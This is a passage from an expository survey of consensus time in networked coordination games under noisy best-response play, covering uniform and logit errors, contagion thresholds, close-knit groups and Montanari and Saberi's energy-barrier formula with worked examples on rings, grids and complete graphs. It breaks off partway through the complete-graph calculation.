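# Consensus time in networked coordination games under noisy best-response play

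## The game, the update rule and how time is measured

In a coordination game, people gain by doing the same thing as the people they deal with, as when drivers keep to the same side of the road or colleagues use compatible software. In a networked coordination game, each player sits at a node of a network and plays only against their neighbours, the players they are linked to. Game theorists study what happens when these players revise their choices repeatedly, usually choosing the best response to their neighbours' choices and occasionally a worse one. Eventually everyone uses the same strategy, and the time this takes is called the consensus time. It can be a few rounds of revision on some networks, but on others it grows exponentially with the number of players, so that even a modest population would in practice never reach consensus.

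Economists, probabilists and statistical physicists have attributed differences in consensus time to small neighbourhoods, to how tightly connected the whole network is, to the size of one strategy's advantage combined with the frequency of mistakes, and to long-range links. These explanations partly contradict one another. Some of the apparent disagreement about networks arises because researchers have sometimes assumed different kinds of mistake or measured time to different end points.

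### The game

Call the two strategies + and −. Young (2010), in *The Dynamics of Social Innovation*, treats − as the status quo (the handshake) and + as an innovation (the written contract), and gives each pair of neighbours these payoffs:

| | Neighbour plays + | Neighbour plays − |
|---|---|---|
| **Player plays +** | 1 + g | 0 |
| **Player plays −** | 0 | 1 |

The payoff gain g is how much higher the payoff is for matching on + than for matching on −. Each player uses the same strategy against all neighbours and adds up the payoffs. The number of neighbours is the player's degree, d. If k of them play +, then + gives a total of (1+g)k and − gives d − k, so + is the better reply when the share k/d exceeds the adoption threshold, 1/(2+g). The threshold is 40% of neighbours for g = 0.5, a third for g = 1 and a quarter for g = 2.

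A second way of writing the same condition makes the later mathematics easier. Give each player i a number x_i, which is +1 for a player on + and −1 for a player on −. Montanari and Saberi (2010), in *The spread of innovations in social networks*, define a bias h, which for the table above equals g/(2+g) and so lies between 0 and 1, and the threshold becomes (1−h)/2. The best response, meaning the strategy that earns most against what the neighbours are doing at this moment, depends on the sign of a single quantity:

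K = hd + (neighbours on +) − (neighbours on −).

K is the net push toward +. With g = 1 the bias is 1/3, so a player with four neighbours gets a constant push of 4/3 toward +, equivalent to 4/3 extra neighbours who always play +.

Because h is positive, + is the better reply when the neighbours split evenly. Game theorists, following John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, call such a strategy risk-dominant, meaning that it is the sensible choice for someone who has no idea what the others will do. A payoff-dominant strategy is the one that earns everyone the most when all play it. The two coincide in the table, but they can differ in other games. Suppose two hunters can each chase a stag or a hare. A hare always brings 3, while a stag brings 4 if both hunt it and 0 to a hunter who tries alone. Both would be better off hunting stag, yet hare is the better reply whenever the other hunter is more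 than 25% likely to choose hare. Hare is therefore the risk-dominant strategy, +, and stag the payoff-dominant one. *Rapid Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks* (Kreindler and Young, 2012) gives a formula for such cases: take what a player loses by leaving a match on +, subtract what a player loses by leaving a match on −, and divide the result by the loss from leaving a match on −. For the hunters this gives (3 − 1)/1 = 2, so their choices follow the same course as in the simple table with g = 2. *Coordination Games and Local Interactions* (Weidenholzer, 2010) notes that in this class of models, consensus on + is sometimes consensus on the worse outcome.

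### How players revise

In most of these models, each player has a Poisson clock that rings at random times, on average once per unit of time. When it rings, the player looks at the neighbours' current strategies and chooses again, without forecasting what they will do next. Two clocks never ring at exactly the same instant, so players revise one at a time.

If players never erred, play could freeze. Blume (1993), in *The Statistical Mechanics of Best-Response Strategy Revision*, studied error-free players on a square grid, each with four neighbours. When the threshold is below a quarter, one + neighbour is enough to convert a player. Two adjacent players on + then never switch back, and + spreads from them to the entire grid. A lone + player switches back if it revises before its neighbours do, but + takes over if any of the four neighbours revises first, which happens with probability 4/5.

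When the gain is smaller and the threshold lies between a quarter and a half, a player needs two + neighbours to switch to +. Montanari and Saberi (2018) point out in *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games and Ising Models* that, without mistakes, a finite cluster of + cannot grow beyond the smallest rectangle that contains it. Each player just outside the rectangle has at most one + neighbour. If a player beside the rectangle switches to + in error, the next player along that side has two + neighbours and switches as a best response, then the next does the same, until the cluster has gained a whole row from one error.

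Two rules for such errors dominate the literature. Under the uniform-error rule a player picks the better reply with probability 1 − ε and otherwise chooses between the two strategies by a fair coin, so every mistake has the same probability, ε/2, however much it costs. The other is the logit rule, which Blume brought into the study of network games in *The statistical mechanics of strategic interaction* (1993). In Montanari and Saberi's notation a revising player picks + with probability

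1 / (1 + exp(−2βK)).

The parameter β measures precision. At β = 0 players choose each action with equal probability, and as β goes to infinity the rule approaches exact best response. In between, errors become exponentially rarer as the resulting payoff loss increases.

A player with four neighbours, two playing + and two playing −, has K = 4/3 when the gain is 1 and β = 1. Since exp(−8/3) is about 0.07, the player picks + with probability 1/1.07, or 0.94. The other cases work the same way. The last column gives the uniform-error rule with ε = 0.1 for comparison.

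| Neighbours on + | Payoff of + | Payoff of − | K | Picks + (logit) | Picks + (uniform errors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | −8/3 | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | −2/3 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 4/3 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 10/3 | 0.999 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 8 | 0 | 16/3 | nearly 1 | 0.95 |

The response function gives the probability of picking + for each share of neighbours on +. It is a step for uniform errors and a smooth S-shaped curve for logit, and the difference matters most for the first few adopters. Under logit, a player whose four neighbours are all on − picks + once in two hundred revisions. After that player switches, a neighbour follows about once in five revisions, because switching now loses only one unit of payoff. Under uniform errors, both moves have a one-in-twenty chance.

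The models mostly leave open why people would err in either way. Blume (1995), in *Population Games*, lists experimentation, shifting preferences and unmodelled limits on reasoning as possible reasons. Kreindler and Young show that response functions of the same general shape as logit can also arise without error, when players always take the better option but their payoffs fluctuate from moment to moment. In their model, the response depends only on the share of neighbours on +. In Montanari and Saberi's formula above, however, K grows with the number of neighbours, so a player with forty neighbours errs far less often than a player with four who faces the same split. Values of β are therefore not comparable across papers without conversion.

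### Where play settles

The logit rule has a mathematical advantage that explains its popularity. One function of the whole population's state governs the long run. Physicists call it the energy:

H = −Σ x_i x_j − Σ h_i x_i,

where the first sum runs over all links, the second over all players, and h_i is the bias h times the degree of player i. Each link whose two ends agree lowers H by 1, each link whose ends differ raises it by 1, and each player on + lowers it further by h_i. This is the energy of the Ising model, a standard description of a magnet in which neighbouring atoms tend to point the same way, with h in the role of an outside magnetic field. Results about magnets therefore apply directly to games.

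Switching one player from − to + changes H by −2K, and the logit rule picks + over − at odds of exp(2βK) to 1. Suppose each state of the population has a probability proportional to exp(−βH), and compare two states that differ only in that player's choice. The state with the player on + is exp(2βK) times as probable as the other, and the switch into it is exp(2βK) times as probable as the switch out. Probability therefore flows equally in both directions between the two states. Because this holds for every such pair, the distribution does not change over time. Errors make every state reachable from every other, so this is the only stationary distribution, and play converges to it from any start. Blume proved in *Population Games* that logit play balances pair by pair in this way exactly when a single function, called a potential, gives every player's gain or loss from switching. All symmetric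 games with two players and two strategies have a potential. No such formula for the stationary distribution is available for uniform errors on a general network, so theorists count errors instead.

The most probable state is the one with the lowest energy, which is everyone on +. It makes every link agree and aligns every player with the bias h_i, so it minimises each term of H separately. Everyone on − also makes every link agree but goes against the bias, so its energy is higher by 4h times the number of links. For 100 players with four neighbours each, there are 200 links. With g = 1 and β = 1, consensus on + is then about 10^115 times as probable in the long run as consensus on −, and everyone is on + about 99.8% of the time. As Blume stresses, the logit rule selects + on any graph.

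### The long-run results of 1993

Three studies from 1993 reached the same conclusion about which convention is selected. In *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, Mailath, Kandori and Rob (1993) had everyone interact with everyone and let players err with a small fixed probability. They proved that in large populations only the risk-dominant convention survives as errors become rare. In *The Evolution of Conventions*, Young (1993) had players respond to incomplete information about past play, and found that one convention is typically in force almost all the time when mistakes are very rare. Blume found that the risk-dominant convention is also selected when players follow the logit rule and interact with local neighbours.

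Counting errors explains the first of these results. When everyone plays everyone and g = 1, roughly a third of the population must err at about the same time to make + the better reply for the rest, whereas switching back to − requires errors by roughly two thirds. Both events are improbable, but as the error rate ε shrinks toward zero, the ratio of the first probability to the second grows without limit. The process therefore leaves − more easily than it leaves +, and over an infinite horizon it spends nearly all its time on +.

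The selection of + is less robust than the agreement of three models suggests. Blume shows in *Population Games* that the uniform rule can fail to select on small networks because the number of neighbours playing + must be a whole number. Suppose every player has three neighbours and g is below 1, so that the threshold lies between a third and a half. A player then needs two neighbours on + to prefer + and two on − to prefer −, so best responses are the same as they would be without the bias. With uniform errors, both conventions persist in the long run, while the logit rule still selects + because the unequal payoffs affect the error rates. James Bergin and Barton Lipman let the error rate depend on the state of play. In Blume's example of their argument, players whose best response is − err at rate ε² and players whose best response is + err at rate ε, which selects − whenever the threshold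 of + exceeds a third.

Even where the selection result holds, it specifies where play ends up but not how long it takes to get there. Blume computed both the long-run outcome and the waiting time for the case in which everyone plays everyone and the threshold is 40%. With 100 players and a 10% chance of a random choice at each revision, the long-run distribution has two peaks, one at 93 players on + and one at 2, and the first is 20,000 times as high as the second. But a population of only 25, starting from consensus on −, needs on the order of a million revisions per player to reach consensus on +, and 10^15 when the chance of a random choice is 1%. Weidenholzer puts slow convergence first among the drawbacks of models in which everyone meets everyone, because in a large population the predicted outcome may not arrive within any economically relevant time. Glenn Ellison, also in 1993, was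 the first to compare waiting times across networks.

### Four networks

Researchers use a network's expansion to describe how its shape affects consensus time. The cut of a group of players is the number of links between members and non-members. Dividing the cut by the group's size gives the average number of outside links per member. The network's expansion is the smallest value of this ratio over all groups up to a stated size, usually half the population. A family of graphs is an expander if its expansion stays above a fixed positive constant however large the graphs become, so every group of up to half the players has many outside links relative to its size.

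Four graphs recur throughout the literature. In the complete graph everyone is a neighbour of everyone else. In a ring, players sit on a circle and have links to the nearest few on each side. The grid is the square lattice, usually with opposite edges joined so that nobody sits on a border. A random regular graph is a uniformly random choice among all the graphs in which each player has the same given degree. Here they are with 10,000 players, with degree four in every case but the first:

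| Network | Degree | Smallest cut of a half | Expansion (groups up to half) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete graph | 9,999 | 25,000,000 | 5,000 |
| Ring, two neighbours each side | 4 | 6 | 0.0012 |
| Grid, 100 by 100 | 4 | 200 | 0.04 |
| Random regular graph | 4 | grows in proportion to the population | above a constant, whatever the size |

Every player has four neighbours on the ring, the grid and the random graph, but the networks differ in how many links large groups have to the rest of the population, relative to their size. Montanari and Saberi cite the theorem that random regular graphs of degree three or more are expanders with high probability, while on the ring and the grid expansion falls toward zero as the population grows.

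Cuts matter because they enter the energy directly. If a group S plays + and everyone else plays −, the energy stands above that of consensus on − by

2 × (cut of S) − 2 × (sum of h_i over the members of S).

The first term is the energy added by disagreement along the group's border, and the second is the benefit its members get from the bias. When all players have degree d, the group has lower energy than consensus on − only if it has fewer than hd outside links per member. For degree four and g = 1, that limit is 4/3. An arc of five players on the ring above has six outside links, or 1.2 per member, which is below the limit. A lone adopter has four, which is above the limit on any of the three networks. The first adopters therefore always raise the energy, and in the low-noise theory the waiting time depends on how far the energy must rise.

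### Three clocks

Researchers have timed the process in three ways. The strictest measures the time until every player is on + at once. Montanari and Saberi start from the worst possible state and take the time at which the probability that full consensus has not yet occurred falls to 1/e, about 37%. Time here is in revisions per player. Some other papers count single revisions, including *Metastability of Logit Dynamics for Coordination Games* (2011), where one randomly chosen player moves at each step, so their figures must be divided by the number of players for comparison.

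Full consensus can be a misleading target in a noisy population. Young gives the example of a β close to zero, where + is barely more likely than −. All n players will eventually be on + together by chance, after on the order of 2^n single revisions, but many will soon return to −. Large populations have a milder form of this problem even when errors are rare. With degree four, g = 1 and β = 1, a player whose neighbors all play + still picks − about once in 43,000 revisions. In a population of a million, about 23 players are therefore on − at a typical moment, and all players are on + less than one ten-billionth of the time, even though a social scientist would say that the population had agreed.

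A second measure is therefore the time until a stated share of players has adopted +. Kreindler and Young start with everyone playing − and measure the expected time until at least half play +, because they consider the population to have escaped the status quo by then. Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2019) likewise bound the expected time until a given proportion has adopted. Young requires that a share p play + and that, at every later time, the probability that at least this share still plays + be p or higher. This condition excludes innovations that catch on briefly and die out. It also makes the waiting time infinite when noise is too high for the required share to persist.

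Mixing time, the third measure of time, is how long the process takes to come close to its long-run distribution from any starting state. *Mixing Time and Stationary Expected Social Welfare of Logit Dynamics* (2010) distinguishes it from hitting time, the expected time to reach one particular state, and the two can differ greatly. At β = 0 a player's first revision erases all trace of that player's starting strategy, so a population of 100 mixes within a handful of revisions per player, but it would take more than 10^28 revisions per player, on average, for all of them to land on + together. When noise is low enough that the long-run distribution puts almost all its probability on consensus at +, play cannot mix before most runs have reached that state, so a long consensus time implies a mixing time at least as long. The population may look settled for much of that time. *Metastability of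 Logit Dynamics for Coordination Games* describes play that stays near one distribution for a long while and, on the scale of the mixing time, jumps to another.

Much of the mathematical work on the Ising model concerns mixing, and it often assumes that neither direction has an advantage (h = 0). Montanari and Saberi warn against applying those results to games. On a square grid of n players with no bias, the mixing time at low noise grows exponentially in the square root of n, but they expect it to grow only as a power of n with any positive bias. *Convergence to Equilibrium of Logit Dynamics for Strategic Games* (2012) gives an upper bound on mixing time for coordination games on every network, but the bound is too general to distinguish a ring from a random graph of the same degree.

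## The view that small neighbourhoods make consensus fast

Economists first explained differences in consensus time by how many people each player interacts with. In *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, Ellison (1993) concluded that a large population in which everyone meets everyone stays for a very long time on whichever strategy it began with. He also concluded that if each player meets only a small set of neighbours, rare mistakes can move the population to the risk-dominant strategy soon enough to matter.

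### Counting errors on a complete graph and on a ring

Ellison assumed uniform errors, so a revising player picks the worse reply with a fixed probability u, which is ε/2 in the notation used so far. When u is small, the waiting time is of order 1/u^m, where m is the smallest number of errors after which best responses alone can complete the change. The exponent is m because m players have to err before the first of them revise again and correct themselves.

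On a complete graph with N players and an adoption threshold of 40%, errors alone must bring 40% of the other N − 1 players to + before best responses take over. In Weidenholzer's example with 101 players, it takes 40 errors to move the population from − to + and 60 to move it back. With 1,001 players, the move to + takes 400 errors. Each additional player therefore multiplies the wait by a roughly constant factor, so the wait grows exponentially with the population. Kandori, Mailath and Rob had already illustrated the problem with the QWERTY keyboard, which has so many users that independent switches to a better layout would almost never be enough to displace it.

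On a ring where each player interacts with the k nearest players on each side, k adjacent errors are enough to move everyone to +, whatever the length of the ring. Suppose k adjacent players choose + by mistake. The player just outside each end of this block then has k of its 2k neighbours playing +, and half is enough to make it switch because + is risk-dominant. The block grows to k + 2 players, and the same argument applies to the next player at each end until the whole ring plays +.

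Leaving + is much harder than reaching it. In a block of k + 1 adjacent players on +, every member has the other k as neighbours, so none of them gains by switching, and the block will grow again from its ends. To remove + for good, errors must break up every such block, which takes at least one error for every k + 1 players. Once N exceeds (k + 1)², leaving + takes more errors than reaching it.

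| Network, threshold 40% | Errors to reach +, 101 players | Errors to leave +, 101 players | Errors to reach +, 1,001 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete graph | 40 | 60 | 400 |
| Ring, 1 neighbour each side | 1 | at least 50 | 1 |
| Ring, 5 neighbours each side | at most 5 | at least 16 | at most 5 |

These counts give orders of magnitude for very small u. *Fast convergence in evolutionary models* (Ellison, Fudenberg and Imhof, 2016) proves an explicit bound for the ring with one neighbour on each side. The expected time until at least a share 1 − 4u of players have + as their better reply is at most 2/u² revisions per player, from any starting state and for any number of players above two. Blume's example, in which 25 players who all meet one another need about a million revisions each, has u = 5%. The same calculation for 100 players gives about 10^24 revisions each. On the ring, u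 = 5% gives a bound of 800 expected revisions per player until at least 80% have + as their better reply, whether there are 25 players or a million.

The true figure on the ring is far lower still. With u = 5%, a player surrounded by − switches to + by mistake once in twenty revisions on average. That player and its two neighbours are equally likely to revise next, so a neighbour adopts + before the player reverts about two times in three. The pair then grows by roughly one player on each side in the time a player takes to revise once. Because such blocks start in many places, about nine players in ten are on + after some ten revisions each, however long the ring.

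Ellison's proof makes this reasoning exact with an argument that later authors borrowed. It takes a short stretch of the ring and assumes that everyone outside it always plays −. Even then, everyone in the stretch plays + with high probability after some fixed time T. In the actual game, outsiders sometimes play +, which can only raise this probability. T depends on the stretch and on u but not on the number of other stretches, so the same T works for a ring of any size.

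Local interaction also makes the selection of + more robust to uneven error rates. Bergin and Lipman's uneven error rates can reverse the long-run outcome on the complete graph. On the ring, they only make the k errors that start the spread of +, each at rate u², as improbable as 2k errors at rate u. Leaving + still takes at least N/(k + 1) errors, which grows with the population, so + is still selected in a large enough ring. Weidenholzer credits this argument to Lee, Szeidl and Valentinyi.

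### Spread without errors

On the ring, errors only start the process, and best responses complete it. Morris (2000), in *Contagion*, asked which other networks allow this. He studied an infinite population in which each player has a bounded number of neighbours, there are no errors, and all players best-respond simultaneously in every period. Contagion occurs if some finite group of initial adopters can bring everyone to +. Each network has a contagion threshold, the largest adoption threshold at which contagion is possible. The contagion threshold is the same if players revise one at a time in random order.

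No network has a contagion threshold above one half. Suppose players switch to + only when more than half their neighbours have adopted it. Each new adopter then has more links to earlier adopters than to non-adopters, so its switch reduces the number of links between the two groups. That number starts finite and falls by at least one with each switch, so the spread must stop. Only a risk-dominant strategy can spread through a whole population in this way.

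Cohesive groups can stop contagion even when the adoption threshold is below one half. Morris calls a group p-cohesive if every member has at least a share p of its neighbours inside the group. If everyone in a group still playing − has more than 60% of their neighbours inside it, and the adoption threshold is 40%, nobody in the group will ever switch, even if all outsiders do. Morris proved that contagion fails exactly when, whatever finite set of players adopts first, the remaining players include an infinite group cohesive enough to resist. On the square grid, all the players above a horizontal line form such a group for any threshold above a quarter, because those in its bottom row have three of their four neighbours inside. On a line, a stretch of players cannot resist at thresholds below one half, because the player at its end has half its neighbours outside.

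| Network | Neighbours per player | Contagion threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Line, one neighbour each side | 2 | 1/2 |
| Line, two neighbours each side | 4 | 1/2 |
| Square grid | 4 | 1/4 |
| Square grid with diagonals | 8 | 3/8 |
| Square grid, everyone up to two steps away in each direction | 24 | 5/12 |
| Line of three-player regions, each player linked to their own region and to one player in each adjoining region | 4 | 1/4 |
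| Hierarchy, one superior and three subordinates | 4 | 1/4 |

Four of these networks have four neighbours per player, but their thresholds are not all the same. On the grids, the threshold rises as neighbourhoods get larger. Morris found two conditions that together put the threshold close to one half. The first is that the number of players within n steps of a given group grows more slowly than exponentially in n. The second is that, far from the first adopters, roughly the same share of each player's neighbours is closer to those adopters than the player is. When growth is exponential, a strategy that spreads quickly at first reaches players who have few links to one another, so none of them has enough neighbours playing + to adopt it.

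### Small steps on the grid

With a payoff gain of 1, the adoption threshold is one third, which is above the grid's contagion threshold, so adoption needs repeated errors to spread. Counting those errors makes fast consensus look unlikely. From consensus on −, two players who touch at a corner can err together. The two players adjacent to both of them then switch, and the four form a stable square. One more error beside the square is enough to make a whole row switch. On a 100 by 100 grid with opposite edges joined, filling the rest takes another 194 errors.

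But those errors need not happen at the same time. Ellison (2000), in *Basins of Attraction*, showed that change is faster when it can pass through intermediate resting points. He gave the example of a mouse that needs two mutations to become a bat, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance per generation. If the half-changed animal cannot survive, both mutations have to occur together, which takes about a million generations. If a mouse with a flap of skin can live and breed, the mutations can occur one after the other, which takes about two thousand.

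Ellison used a convention's radius and coradius to bound how long play takes to reach it. The radius is the fewest errors that can take play out of the convention's basin of attraction, the set of states from which best responses lead back to it. The coradius is the fewest errors needed to reach the convention from the worst starting point. The modified coradius is calculated the same way, except that the radius of each intermediate resting point is subtracted from the number of errors on a path. If a convention's radius exceeds its modified coradius, play settles there in the long run, and the expected wait is at most of order (1/u) raised to the modified coradius, where u is the probability of an error.

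On the grid, every rectangle of + on the path has radius 1, because a single error can enlarge it. There are 194 such rectangles between the first square and consensus, so subtracting their radii cancels the 194 later errors and leaves a modified cost of 2. The radius of consensus on + grows with the grid, since a patch of − inside + shrinks from its corners and lasts only if it wraps around the grid. The wait for + is therefore of order 1/u² at most on a grid of any size, even though + cannot spread by contagion without noise.

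### Close-knit groups

These arguments use the geometry of a ring or a grid, and they assume uniform errors. In *The Diffusion of Innovations in Social Networks*, Young found a condition that covers many networks when players follow the logit rule. He began with what he called the unravelling problem. On his grid, a match on + has a payoff of 3 and a match on − has a payoff of 2, which is the same game as g = 0.5. The first adopter loses 8 by switching and would regain it by switching back, whereas a neighbour who follows loses 3, so small patches of + usually disappear before they grow.

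To see which patches are safe, take a group S and any part S′ of it. Count the links that have one end in S′ and the other in S, counting a link inside S′ once, and divide by the total degree of the members of S′. The group is r-close-knit if this ratio is at least r for every non-empty part:

min over S′ ⊆ S of d(S′, S) / Σ d_i ≥ r,

where d(S′, S) is the count of links and the sum runs over the members of S′. Because the degrees count each internal link twice, a group with no outside links at all scores one half, which is the maximum.

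Being close-knit is a stricter condition than Morris's cohesion. In a two-by-two square on the grid, every player has half their neighbours inside, so the square is ½-cohesive. But it has only four internal links against a total degree of 16, so it is at most ¼-close-knit. Young also draws a larger patch with an overall ratio of 0.4125, just above the 0.4 that his payoffs require. Its tail of four players has a ratio of only 0.375, so the patch can unravel from there.

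A group is safe when r exceeds the adoption threshold, 1/(2+g). When all degrees are equal, this means that the group has fewer than hd outside links per member, so its energy is lower when everyone in it plays + than when everyone plays −, and that no part of it can lower the energy by switching back to −. On the grid, a square with s players on each side is (½ − 1/(2s))-close-knit, so it is safe once s exceeds (2+g)/g. A square of 16 players is enough when g = 1, but it takes 36 players when g = 0.5 and 484 when g = 0.1.

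Young calls a family of graphs close-knit if, for every r below one half, there is a group size k such that every player in every graph of the family belongs to an r-close-knit group of at most k members. Rings and square grids are examples. His theorem covers any such family and any game in which + is risk-dominant. For any small δ, if β is large enough, there is a time, the same for all graphs in the family, after which, with probability at least 1 − δ, at least a share 1 − δ of the population plays +, whatever the starting state.

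The proof generalises Ellison's device:

1. Choose r between the adoption threshold and one half. Every player then belongs to some r-close-knit group S of at most k members.
2. Hold everyone outside S on −. With the outsiders fixed, the state with all of S on + has the lowest energy, so for large β the group spends almost all its time there. After some time, S is entirely on + with probability at least 1 − δ².
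3. There are only finitely many ways to arrange the links of such a group, so one β and one time serve for all of them.
4. Run the real process beside the restricted one, with the same clocks and the same random draws. A player is never less likely to pick + for having more neighbours on it, so anyone on + in the restricted process is also on + in the real one.
5. Each player is therefore on + with probability at least 1 − δ². The expected share on − is at most δ², so the chance that more than a share δ are on − is at most δ.

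These steps do not require + to spread from one group to the next. Morris himself remarked that the groups need not even be linked to one another, because each converts by its own errors. Cohesion therefore hinders the adoption of + without noise but helps it under noise. In the line of three-player regions, tight groups on − stop noise-free contagion at a threshold of a quarter. Two neighbouring regions form a group of six with 9 internal links and a total degree of 24, a ratio of 0.375, so under noise with g = 1 they can adopt + on their own and keep it.

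The theorem's fixed time bound can be large. It is the time a single group needs to coordinate on + without outside help. This time rises quickly with β because the group's early adopters act against their own interest. The required group size also grows as the payoff gain shrinks. The theorem guarantees only near-consensus.

### Few neighbours or local links

"Small neighbourhoods" can mean that each player has few neighbours. It can also mean that links are local, so that a player's neighbours deal mostly with people in the same vicinity and a modest group can have most of its links among its own members. The proofs rely on local links, because these give arcs and squares short borders. They hold even where no two neighbours of the same player are linked, as on the grid and on the ring with one neighbour on each side.

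Ellison compared a ring, where players have few neighbours and local links, with a complete graph, where players have many neighbours and no small group has most of its links within the group. Because the graphs differ in both respects, the comparison cannot show whether having few neighbours or having local links makes consensus fast. Montanari and Saberi call the graphs two extreme cases, and their results imply that neither the number of neighbours nor the number of links is the key property. They instead use a single measure of the whole network, the tilted cutwidth.

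"Small neighbourhoods" can mean that players have few neighbours or that their links are local, and a network can have the first property without the second. Suppose everyone has four neighbours and no small group contains a closed loop, which is roughly how a large random regular graph looks to a typical player. A small connected group of k players then has k − 1 internal links and a total degree of 4k, so the ratio of the two is below a quarter for any k. Young's condition therefore fails for every payoff gain below 2. Morris's hierarchy with three subordinates has the same branching structure, and its contagion threshold is also a quarter. On a ring where each player has four neighbours, Young's condition holds and contagion spreads at any threshold below one half. Young's condition is sufficient for fast consensus but not necessary, so its failure does not prove that consensus is slow.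 However, *Coordination problems on networks revisited* (2021) notes that the convergence time on random graphs can be exponential in the number of players.

A related model shows the same weakness. Ellison and colleagues let each player respond to two fixed neighbours on a ring and to two people drawn at random from the whole population at each revision. Each player still has only four contacts, but with a threshold between a quarter and a half and no errors, a small cluster of + now shrinks from its edges, because a player at the edge usually sees only one adopter among the four. The researchers still proved fast convergence, but only for error rates above 6.5%, where frequent mistakes, rather than growing clusters as on the ring, drive convergence.

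Local links keep the wait for consensus from growing with the population, but the number of neighbours affects how long that wait is. On a ring with k neighbours on each side, the contagion threshold is one half for any k, but the first block takes up to k errors. With an error rate u of 5%, 1/u^k is 20 for k = 1 and 3.2 million for k = 5. If the adoption threshold is 40%, four adjacent errors are enough for k = 5, which lowers the figure to 160,000.

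Links need not all be local, either. Morris considered a line in which everyone knows the r nearest people on each side, and added a hierarchy in which each person has m subordinates. The number of people within n steps then grows exponentially, as it seems to among real acquaintances, yet the contagion threshold is at least r/(2r + m + 1). With 20 neighbours on each side and two subordinates, this bound is 20/43, or about 0.47, so + spreads without errors whenever the payoff gain is above 0.15.

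## The view that an energy barrier sets the time

The ring, the grid and the complete graph each needed an argument of their own, and Young's condition does not settle every network. In 2009 Montanari and Saberi, in *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games*, gave a formula that applies to every network. Their players follow the logit rule, and the clock runs from the worst starting state until everyone is on +. They proved that on any fixed network, as β grows,

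consensus time = exp(2βΓ* + o(β)).

Γ* is the energy barrier, the smallest rise in energy needed to get from the worst starting state to consensus on +. It depends on the network and the bias but not on β. The 2 appears because changing a link from agreement to disagreement raises the energy H by 2, while Γ* counts such a link once. The term o(β) covers everything that becomes negligible relative to β as β grows. Doubling β therefore roughly squares the wait at low noise. If the barrier grows in proportion to the population, the wait grows exponentially with the population.

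### Why the highest climb sets the wait

A player who switches to + against a negative net push K raises the energy by 2|K|. For large β, a player following the logit rule makes such a switch with probability close to exp(−2β|K|), and makes a switch that lowers the energy with probability close to 1.

If play must take several uphill steps in a row, the probabilities multiply and the rises add up, so a climb of total height E succeeds about once in exp(βE) attempts. Nearly all attempts fail. In *Exploring Metastability in Ising models*, Jacquier (2025) counts these repeated failures among the reasons a magnet can stay so long in the wrong state.

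Most routes also have dips. Suppose a route climbs 3, falls 2 to a resting point, and then climbs 4 before running down to consensus. The rises add up to 7, but the wait is about exp(5β):

1. Play needs a time of about exp(3β) to reach the resting point.
2. From there the way back requires a climb of 2 and the way forward a climb of 4, so play goes forward first only about once in exp(2β) visits.
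3. The product is exp(5β), and 5 is the height of the route's highest point above its start.

Ellison's modified coradius makes the same correction by subtracting the radius of each resting point. Under the logit rule, however, the steps have different heights. Of the several routes that may lead to consensus, the one with the lowest peak energy dominates as β grows, because every other route is exponentially slower.

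Montanari and Saberi prove this by following the probability that play has not yet reached consensus, which eventually shrinks by a constant factor per unit of time. A good route out of every state gives a lower bound on the rate of shrinking, and a set of states that play rarely leaves gives an upper bound with the same exponent. *Convergence to Equilibrium of Logit Dynamics for Strategic Games* proves the corresponding result for mixing times in any game with a potential. At low noise, the exponent is β times the least climb needed to get between two states, taken for the pair where that climb is largest.

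### The cheapest order of adoption

When only a group S plays +, the energy stands above that of consensus on − by twice cut(S) − Σ h_i, the group's outside links less its members' total bias. Consider a route on which players adopt one at a time and nobody goes back. Such a route is simply an ordering of the players. Its first t players form a group S_t, and the highest point of the route is the group with the largest excess of cut over bias. The best ordering keeps that worst group as cheap as possible:

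Γ(G; h) = min over orderings, max over t, of [cut(S_t) − Σ h_i over S_t].

Montanari and Saberi call this quantity the tilted cutwidth. With no bias, it is the ordinary cutwidth of the graph. If the players are placed in a line, the width of that ordering is the largest number of links that pass over any one gap in the line. The cutwidth is the smallest width that any ordering achieves. The bias lowers the count at each gap by h_i for each player i who has already adopted.

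Cutwidth had already appeared in a bound for the unbiased Ising model. Berger, Kenyon and colleagues, in *Glauber Dynamics on Trees and Hyperbolic Graphs*, showed that the relaxation time, a close relative of the mixing time, is at most

n × exp((4 × cutwidth + 2 × largest degree) × β).

Their proof turns any state into any other by switching players in the order that achieves the cutwidth. The bound holds at every β and its dependence on n is explicit, but it can be far from tight. On the ring where each player has two neighbours, it gives an exponent of 12β, while the true exponent is 4β. The method also carries over poorly to games with a bias. Montanari and Saberi report that on a square grid it still gives a bound exponential in √n, far above the growth they expect.

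### Two networks in full

On a ring where each player has one neighbour on each side, every h_i is 2h. Let the players adopt in order around the circle. Until the circle closes, the adopters form an arc with two outside links, so after t adoptions the cut minus the bias is 2 − 2ht. This is largest at t = 1, where it equals 2 − 2h. No ordering can do better, because every route out of consensus on − begins with a single adopter, and every single adopter stands at 2 − 2h. Nor is any other starting state harder. If some players are on + and others are not, a player on − has a neighbour on +, and for that player K is at least 2h. Adoption then lowers the energy, and the same holds for the next player along, until everyone is on +. Hence

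Γ* = 2 − 2h,

and the consensus time is exp(4β(1−h)) to leading order. With a payoff gain of 1, h is 1/3 and the expression is exp(8β/3), which is 14 at β = 1 and 207 at β = 2.

Wider rings work in the same way. With k neighbours on each side, the first k adopters in an arc are all linked to one another, so no group of their size has a smaller cut. After t of them have adopted, the cut minus the bias is

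t × (2k(1−h) + 1 − t).

For k = 5 and an adoption threshold of 40%, h is 0.2 and the barrier is the peak of t(9 − t), which is 20. For k = 1 at the same threshold, the barrier is 1.6. The barrier grows roughly with the square of k but does not depend on the length of the ring. Montanari and Saberi's general bound for these rings, 4k², is 100 for k = 5.

On the complete graph h_i = h(n−1), and all groups of the same size have the same energy, so the order of adoption makes no difference. A group of k players has k(n−k) outside links and a total bias of kh(n−1). The cut minus the bias is therefore

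k × [n − h(n−1) − k].

This is a parabola in k. It peaks when k is half of n − h(n−1), at a height of

Γ* = [n − h(n−1)]²/4, or about (1−h)²n²/4,

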